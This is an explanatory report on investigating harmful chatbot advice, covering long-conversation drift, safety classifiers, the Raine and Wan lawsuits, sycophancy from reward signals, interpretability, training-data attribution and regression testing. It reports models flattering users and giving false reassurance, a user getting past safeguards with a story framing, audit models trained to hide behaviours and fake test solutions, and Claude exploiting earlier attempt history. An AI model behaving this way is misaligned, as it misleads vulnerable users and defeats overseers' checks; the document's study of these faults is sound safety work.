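The best-known experiment on long conversations, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code or solving word problems, not on harmful advice. It divided each of 600 instructions into small pieces, and a second model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. The models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the full instruction at the start.

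The models could usually still do the task. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. They tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and rely on their early answers even after the user gave information that contradicted them. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, and setting the temperature to 0 did little to prevent it.

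A patient who mentions a symptom first, a medicine later and a kidney disease last reveals facts in the same way. If the chatbot suggests a dose before the patient mentions the kidney disease, it may keep to that dose. The team can test this by putting all the patient's facts into a single message. When Laban and Hayashi did so with their tasks, the models recovered to about 95% of their original scores. A safe answer to the combined message would suggest that the model can give the right advice but failed to do so when the facts were spread over several messages.

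The experiment's relevance here is limited because all the tasks had checkable solutions, the users were simulated, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models still have the problem, though in some cases less severely. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, the gap on a 100-point scale ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack ability, and report that correcting this recovers much of the loss. If they are right, a clinic could gain a lot from software that asks patients to confirm what they mean. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes the change over a conversation as a random process that stays within limits, rather than steady decay.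 It also makes a distinction useful to investigators, between losing information and departing from intended behaviour. A chatbot that remembers a patient's allergy but reassures them anyway has a different fault from one that forgets the allergy and needs its context repaired.

### Safety in long conversations

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 simulated psychiatric patients, all played by GPT-5.2. A conversation ended when the chatbot crossed a set boundary, most often by promising that everything would be fine. On average, this happened at turn 9.21 when patients followed a fixed script and at turn 4.64 when they adapted their messages to any sign of weakness in the chatbot, although the chatbots crossed a boundary about equally often in both cases. A test of three or four turns would have missed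 many of these failures. GPT-5.2 also wrote the boundaries and judged the answers, so the turn numbers are only a rough guide to what real patients would encounter.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found that models gave safe answers less often as users kept pursuing a harmful aim. It attributed the decline to the users' persistence, not to the number of turns alone.

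Moore and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by keeping the last part of each real conversation the same and changing only how much came before it. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also made models less protective in general and more likely to support delusions, but the researchers detected no effect on whether models actively helped with harm. The ratings came from a model and matched human reviewers' ratings only 77.9% of the time, and all the conversations came from 18 people.

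A year earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) had said that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to make the models fail. That is a good result on a hard test, but a user may raise the same subject many times. If each answer independently had a 95% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 20 would be about 64%.

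In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It didn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, but a rate of 95% can't rise by half, so OpenAI must have used a harder test or a different measure than it did in October. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

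The May update also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when it detects a serious risk. OpenAI's evaluations scored their factual accuracy at 4.34 out of 5, so some notes contain errors. If the trace omits a note, an investigator can't tell from it whether the note influenced the answer.

### What attack classifiers add

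An attack classifier is a model that scores a message, an answer or a whole conversation for signs of an attack or dangerous content. An input or output filter can act when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. An investigator can use the stored score of a harmful exchange to tell whether the classifier missed it (a low score) or the threshold or the software behind it failed (a high score but no action). These failures need different repairs.

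Recall is the share of dangerous messages that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are dangerous. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision. OpenAI's October post compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 475 real cases and raise 9,995 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be right. The right threshold therefore depends on what the software does with a flagged message. Blocking every one would mostly affect ordinary users, while offering a phone number would barely inconvenience them.

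OpenAI acknowledged errors of both kinds in 2025 but published no rates for them. The August post said that some content had escaped blocking, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. The May 2026 post gave scores for the safety summaries but no error rates for classifiers. An operator that buys a classifier should measure recall and precision on its own users' messages, since a figure from general traffic may not apply to a clinic, where patients mention overdoses and pain every day. It should also test with recent attacks. People reword jailbreaks that stop working, so a high score on last year's collection can be misleading.

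A classifier that reads one message at a time can also miss harmful requests in long conversations. A question like "How many would be too many?" looks harmless unless the software scores the earlier messages too.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about suicide methods and encouraged him, and that the company sold a defective product without warning parents. These allegations have not been proven.

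OpenAI denies responsibility. Its reply, quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. The company said its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also said he had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, years before he used ChatGPT, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

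Orlins's newsletter *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, which takes the family's side, adds details from both filings. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI said ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was "building a character" for a story.

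These claims are compatible. If they are all true, the classifier detected the danger, and an investigator would ask why so many flags didn't change what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI could test the claim about the character story by replaying the conversation with the same requests restated without the story, at the same points, and comparing the failure rates. It could also keep the story and remove the earlier messages. Outsiders can't run either test because the logs are sealed.

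### The Wan suit

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged advice to reduce her anti-seizure drug. Their suit describes a different kind of case, in which she did not disguise her request or try to defeat a safeguard. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* summarises their account. Wan, who had severe epilepsy, worried that her medicine was affecting her speech before job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it, and GPT-4o allegedly wrote a schedule that took her from her full dose to none in about 25 days. She died in February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents accuse OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence.

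The *New York Times* reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), the history contained more than 270,000 messages, and the chatbot allegedly told her not to worry. That much text would almost certainly not fit into one context window, so an investigator would need to know which messages the model had received each time she described a symptom, and whether they included the dose she had reached.

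OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older model, which it has since withdrawn, and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. It also says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI had not yet answered in court, and no court has ruled on the claims. Better new models would reduce the danger to current users but don't explain what happened to Wan. If OpenAI still has the old model, it could replay the conversation from each turn to find out when the reassurance began.

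### When "misuse" describes the cause

"Misuse" can be an accurate description. Suppose someone spends hours rewriting a request, gets dozens of refusals, and finally obtains dangerous instructions through an elaborate disguise. If the chatbot responds safely to the plain request in every replay, and no ordinary user writes anything like the disguised one, the attack was a contributing cause. Reporting only that "the chatbot gave dangerous instructions" would leave out what explains the failure and might lead the operator to restrict thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

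The word can also shift blame away from a product that should have withstood the use. People in distress talk about their distress, and a chatbot that offers to discuss anything at any hour will attract such conversations even if its terms of use forbid them. Putting a request inside a story takes no technical skill, so a developer can expect teenagers to try it. OpenAI's August 2025 post shows that problems with long conversations were foreseeable by then at the latest. But the post appeared after Raine's death, so it doesn't show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

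OpenAI's argument has some force. No developer can make a model safe against every user, and Business Standard notes that users make their own choices. The National Law Review adds that a harmful outcome doesn't by itself establish legal responsibility, though a disclaimer doesn't settle questions about design and foreseeable risks. Courts also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, which can be defective, or a service that provides information. Business Standard cites a Reuters report on a growing number of suits that depend on this question.

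An investigator doesn't have to decide whether the user misused the chatbot, which is a judgment for lawyers. Replays with and without the user's wording can test whether it raised the failure rate, and stored sessions can help establish whether the operator should have expected it. If a search finds 50 people who wrote something similar for ordinary reasons, the use was foreseeable. The incident record should therefore give both failure rates and the number of similar sessions, without using the word "misuse".

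### Repairs and the answers they cost

The quickest repair for a new jailbreak is often called rapid response. The team takes the few examples it has, uses a language model to write many variations of them, and trains or adjusts an input classifier to recognise that type of attack. This can take hours, much less time than retraining the main model. The classifier may fail on an attack that works in a different way. If all the examples come from one subject, it may also learn to block the subject instead of the attack, so the team should include ordinary questions about that subject, labelled as harmless, in the training set.

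Training the main model can cover more cases, because the model can then respond to the meaning of a conversation instead of a pattern in the text. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the dangerous part. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's rules 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. An operator that only rents its model has to wait for the developer to do this training.

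An injection needs to be fixed closer to its source. The clinic would delete the planted text, limit who can add documents, and keep the chatbot from taking actions based on something it read.

Removing old text from a long conversation can fix some failures but cause others. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced all of the chatbot's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". In tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Laban and Hayashi instead repeated all of the user's earlier information at every turn. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached when it had all the information at the start. They advise users to begin a new conversation with all the facts in one message. A clinic's software could prepare that message for the patient to check. *AI Psychosis* (2026) gave the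 model a running score of how delusional the user's language had become, which reduced or reversed the tendency of long conversations to amplify such language.

All of these repairs can make a chatbot refuse people it should help. If a new filter wrongly blocks 1% of 2,000 daily questions, 20 patients a day go without an answer, and the parent with the open packet of tablets may be one of them. Those patients seldom complain, so the team has to look for wrongful refusals. It can collect legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as those from carers and nurses about overdoses, and count the refusals before and after each repair. OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without safety summaries. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot refuses unusual questions that deserve an answer.

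The Wan family's argument shows how much useful advice a firm rule could block. IBTimes UK reports that their lawyers compare two parts of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family argues that prescription advice needed an equally firm limit. Such a limit, if it worked, would have prevented the chatbot from giving a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug. Applied to every question about prescriptions, it would also prevent a chatbot from telling a patient not to double a missed dose. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. A clinic could instead have its chatbot refuse to plan any change to a prescribed dose but still answer questions from the drug's leaflet.

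## Faults learned in training

The clinic in the invented example has tested the passage, the system prompt and the earlier turns, so the remaining possible cause is the model itself. A team has reason to suspect the model when the harmful answer still appears with the right passages, a neutral system prompt and a fresh conversation, or when complaints begin just after the provider releases a new version.

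### Comparing two versions

The clinic replays the recorded context on the model's previous version and gets 16 harmful answers in 200, compared with 18 in 200 from the current one. If both versions were equally likely to fail, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 70% of the time. The previous version already had the fault, so the latest update did not introduce it. The update could still have changed the failure rate, since the 95% interval for the change runs from 4.5 percentage points lower to 6.5 higher.

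This doesn't rule out a fault in the model. Both versions come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so they may share a weakness. The name of medicine B was above the passage in every replay, yet both versions still made the mistake in a minority of replays. If another developer's model made it far less often in the same context, the clinic's model would count as a contributing cause, even though the search supplied the wrong leaflet. The clinic also has one harmful answer that the model gave with the right leaflet in its context.

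### How training rewards an answer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In simplified form, the total score is

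R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight the developer gives it.

Changing the weights given to correctness and popularity can change which answer gets the higher total score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for popularity, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, even though nobody has told the model to flatter.

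### OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than it should. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could be a safety problem, especially for users' mental health.

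The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. In some cases users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that they did so generally.

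OpenAI called this an early assessment and published it a week after the release. It gave no failure rates and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test required for release measured it. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' doubts, and later described that decision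 as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to announce small updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected only a subtle change.

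### Why users' approval hid the problem

An A/B test that measures what users like will not catch a fault they enjoy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports how often models approve of what users do and how people react.

Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 requests for advice, where people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so 48% more often on average. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors should take their rubbish with them, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean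 up "commendable". The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

In two of the three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic answer or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or critical chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the chatbot again. A reward based on such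 ratings would therefore train a model to flatter more.

The participants were all in the United States, the conflicts were personal ones, and the researchers mainly measured intentions. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. They therefore can't show how much a flattering answer would influence someone who wants to stop taking a medicine.

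### Models trained to sound warmer

Developers can also accidentally make a model less accurate by training it to be friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot answers from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original on questions with known answers.

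| Subject of the questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe particular models and conditions rather than the average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 when it included a mistaken belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warmer one called coughing "an interesting response".

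To check whether any extra training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. All but the smallest of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who relied on such tests would have missed the loss of accuracy. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also reduced accuracy, though the effect was weaker and less consistent.

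Because sadness widened the gap, investigators who shorten a conversation should check whether removing the user's feelings changes the failure rate. They should also test any line in the prompt that asks for a friendly tone. The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is uncertain, because large developers may train their models more carefully and messages that combine distress with a factual question may be rare. Business Standard notes that neither the *Science* study nor the *Nature* study proves that sycophancy caused Bowen Wan's death. OpenAI could examine that possibility by replaying her conversation on the original model and on a version trained to flatter less.

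### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a more detailed investigation of a harmless habit, and explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to count the mentions. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

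The team then looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as an answer without that setting.

Next, the team took answers given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned the creatures with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

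This didn't explain the goblins in other conversations, because OpenAI had applied that reward only with the Nerdy prompt. The team therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training. As they became more common with the Nerdy prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without it. According to OpenAI, the habit spread partly because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

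OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, its programming assistant. It also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

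The concentration of mentions, the scores and the pattern over time are strong evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit. OpenAI didn't report retraining a model with only that reward removed, however, so the share of the habit it caused is unknown. False reassurance would be harder to investigate than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count. It has no fixed vocabulary, so a grader would have to judge every answer, which would make each step slower and less certain. Filtering the data would also be harder. Even filtering for animal words was difficult, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

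Developers may also need help noticing faults that nobody has thought to count. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find such faults from how users respond.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder separates these into features, many of which people can interpret. OpenAI used one to find what it called a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o.

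Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied this approach to two faulty models. One, fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, had begun to behave badly on other subjects as well. The other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 pairs for the health model and 148 for the validating one. They then estimated how much each feature had contributed to an answer:

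δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction in the activations, a is the activations for this prompt, and ā is their average over many prompts. The term g measures how a small change in the activations would alter the model's error in predicting the answer. A high δ means the feature was active and made that answer more likely. The researchers subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one and kept the 100 features with the largest differences. They tested each feature by strengthening or weakening it while a model wrote new answers.

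The same feature, linked to outrage and extreme language, ranked first for both models. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. This is good evidence that the feature can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't identify the training examples the model learned it from. The formula is an approximation and becomes inaccurate when a feature's effect changes sharply with its strength. The clinic's provider could apply the method to the 18 harmful and 182 safe answers from the replays.

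*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help an investigator. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models with stronger training against confession. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have. The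 agent could also miss the answer despite good evidence. One tool pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent didn't work out that the model was faking solutions to them.

One of the planted behaviours was agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 when it could also read records of automated conversations, many of them several turns long. A sycophancy test that uses only single questions may therefore miss the fault. A team investigating a complaint has an easier task because it already knows what the bad behaviour is, but it still has to find the cause, which AuditBench doesn't test.

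### Searching the training data

If the developer still has its training data, it can look for the examples that taught the fault. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that nobody knows which examples in real datasets caused a fault, so researchers often test search methods on bad examples they have planted. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) instead studied a fault that had arisen by accident and checked their results by retraining.

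The model OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data, normally refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added an innocent instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such requests, with 100 answers to each, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. One stage of its training had used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In some pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused it.

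To find those pairs, Xiao and Aranguri took the difference in activations between the two answers in each pair and compared it with the difference between harmful and safe answers to their test requests. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two differences, changed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model.

| Change before retraining | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
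| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Reverse the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Reverse the labels of the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Removing the highest-ranked pairs cut the failure rate by 63%, and reversing their labels cut it by 78%. But reversing random labels also cut it by about a third, so the ranking may not account for the whole 78%. Reversing labels lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68% and made it refuse more harmless requests. Removing pairs didn't lower the mathematics score and increased those refusals only slightly.

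The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having a language model rate the pairs. But when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the language model's ratings worked better. They tested one fault in one family of models, and few developers publish enough of their data for outsiders to repeat the test on other models.

### Choosing a repair

Repairs to a model differ mainly in whether they remove the fault or only keep it from users. The times below are rough.

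| Repair | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Useless if the earlier version has the same fault |
| Stopgap instruction in the prompt | Hours | The habit stays in the model and may return in some conversations |
| Further training on corrected examples | Days to weeks | Can damage other behaviour, as warmth training did |
| Corrected rewards or data, then retraining | Weeks to months | Doesn't help models already in use or in training |

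A developer will often need more than one remedy, as OpenAI did for both the sycophancy and the goblins. A rollback wouldn't help the clinic, because the previous version fails about 8% of the time in the same context.

A developer that finds a faulty reward should correct it even if a stopgap seems to work, because the developer may use the model's answers to train the next version. After any repair, the developer should test unrelated subjects as well as the reported one, since rewards and training examples can change behaviour well outside the cases they were meant for.

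### What a firm that rents its model can find out

A clinic that rents its model can't inspect the activations, the reward signals or the training data. It can still use replays to measure how often the model fails in a given context, compare exact versions while the provider offers them, and test another developer's model.

If the failure persists after every change to the context, the clinic can report how often the rented service gives harmful advice, but not why. A badly designed reward, mislabelled training examples or a fault in the provider's servers could each lead to the same wrong answer.

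Some providers let customers fine-tune a rented model on their own examples. Ibrahim and colleagues used such a service to make their warm version of GPT-4o, and an operator that wants a friendlier chatbot could introduce the same fault without noticing. If the clinic has customised its model, it can check for this by replaying the context on both the original and the customised version. If only the customised version fails, the clinic's training is the likely cause, and it can remove suspect examples and train again.

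Otherwise, the clinic should send the provider the shortest context that still triggers the failure, without the patient's details, along with the model version, the settings, the number of replays and how many failed. The provider can look for the same fault in other customers' traffic and in its training records. The provider may take months to correct the model, or may never explain what it found, so the clinic shouldn't wait for an answer. The product filter in the clinic's search already excludes the leaflet for medicine B when a question is about medicine A, whatever the model learned in training.

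## Turning the case into a regression test

The clinic in the invented example has added a product filter to its search and rewritten the line about pharmacists. The fault could come back if someone re-indexes the leaflets, edits the prompt or switches models. A regression test lets the team check for it before patients use the changed chatbot. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, and says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start.

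### Four tests from one conversation

The team starts from a copy of the trace with the patient's personal data removed, because the test will be kept much longer than the trace and more people will read it. They shift every date by the same number of days to preserve the gap between doses, and they leave the typing errors in. Then they replay the copy to check that it still fails about 9% of the time.

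The team then saves the 13 earlier turns, the patient's last message, the passage about medicine B and the sampling settings, and reuses them each time the test runs. Each run should use the chatbot's current system prompt, however, because a saved copy of the old one would hide the effect of later edits.

This failing context makes a poor pass-or-fail test because it still contains the wrong leaflet, and the clinic fixed the search rather than the model. When the clinic deleted the line about pharmacists, the model still recommended a double dose in 4% of replays, so a test that allowed no failures would block every release. Anthropic separates capability evaluations, which start with a low pass rate and measure improvement, from regression evaluations, which should pass nearly 100% of the time. The failing context belongs with the capability evaluations, where the clinic can use it to compare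 models and to see how much harm would follow if the search failed again.

For the regression tests, the team makes a second copy of the context with the right leaflet in it and adds one test of the search and one of the whole system.

| Test | What runs | Expected result | Changes it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing context | The model, with the leaflet for medicine B | A failure rate no higher than before | A model that is worse at noticing a wrong leaflet |
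| Repaired context | The model, with the leaflet for medicine A | Almost no failures | A new model or prompt that gives bad advice despite the right leaflet |
| Retrieval | The search alone | The leaflet for medicine A comes first | A faulty index, filter or rewritten query |
| Whole system | The patient's message, sent through all of staging | The patient would receive a safe answer | Faults in how the parts work together |

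The retrieval test only compares document names, so it takes seconds and needs no expert or model to grade it. The clinic can run it on all 40 of the pharmacist's questions after every edit. It can also reveal a fault that the whole-system test misses, because the model usually gives a safe answer even with the wrong leaflet.

Every run should start from the same clean state. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by looking at the history of earlier attempts. Similarly, if a chatbot has a memory, the first run could leave a note saying that doses of medicine A must not be doubled, and later runs might pass only because of that note.

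### Varied wordings and safe questions

Suppose an engineer adds a rule that returns a fixed, safe sentence whenever a message contains both "medicine A" and "missed". The chatbot would then pass every run of a test that copies the patient's exact words. But someone who wrote "forgot my tablet last night" could still get the harmful answer, and so could patients asking about the other eight medicines for which the search had returned the wrong leaflet. Testing only one wording encourages narrow patches like this, because they pass as easily as a real repair and take less work.

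*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on harmful requests in five forms, including Chinese and a mixture of languages, and concluded that testing only one standard wording underestimates how much a model's safety depends on the form of the request. The form may matter more or less for innocent questions about medicines.

The team should therefore write 20 or 30 versions of the patient's question. Some can use a brand name, a misspelling or another language. Others can mention the missed dose in passing, come from a worried relative, or name a different medicine with the same rule. A language model can draft them, but the pharmacist has to check whether the right answer is still the same. It will change in some versions, for example if the patient has already taken two doses and needs urgent advice.

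About a third of the versions should stay hidden from the people who repair the chatbot. If the chatbot passes the visible versions and fails the hidden ones, the repair is probably too narrow. A hidden version that someone has used to improve the chatbot is no longer an independent check, and the team should replace it.

The suite also needs questions that the chatbot must still answer. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it added questions that Claude should answer from its own knowledge, because testing only whether the model searches when it should could produce a model that searches for almost everything. For the clinic, the best such test is the patient's question with medicine B in place of medicine A, because the leaflet for medicine B allows a double dose. A chatbot that rejects every double dose would pass all the tests about medicine A but fail this one.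 The suite should also include questions about opening hours, which the old line about pharmacists was probably there to protect, and legitimate questions that resemble attacks, to catch unnecessary refusals.

### The pass rule and the grader

Anthropic recommends writing each test so that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. "The answer should be safe" is too vague. The clinic's pharmacist could write that an answer fails if it recommends or permits two doses of medicine A together, or if it gives no instruction and doesn't tell the patient whom to ask. A second pharmacist then applies the rule to about 30 stored answers, and the two rewrite it where they disagree. They also write one model answer that should pass, to show that the test can be passed and that the grader accepts a good answer.

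Keyword search is a poor way to grade this rule, because a search for "two doses" would fail an answer that says "never take two doses together" and pass one that says "have both tablets now". In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language model did much better. Its agreement with a person on 185 answers, corrected for chance, was 0.86 out of 1.

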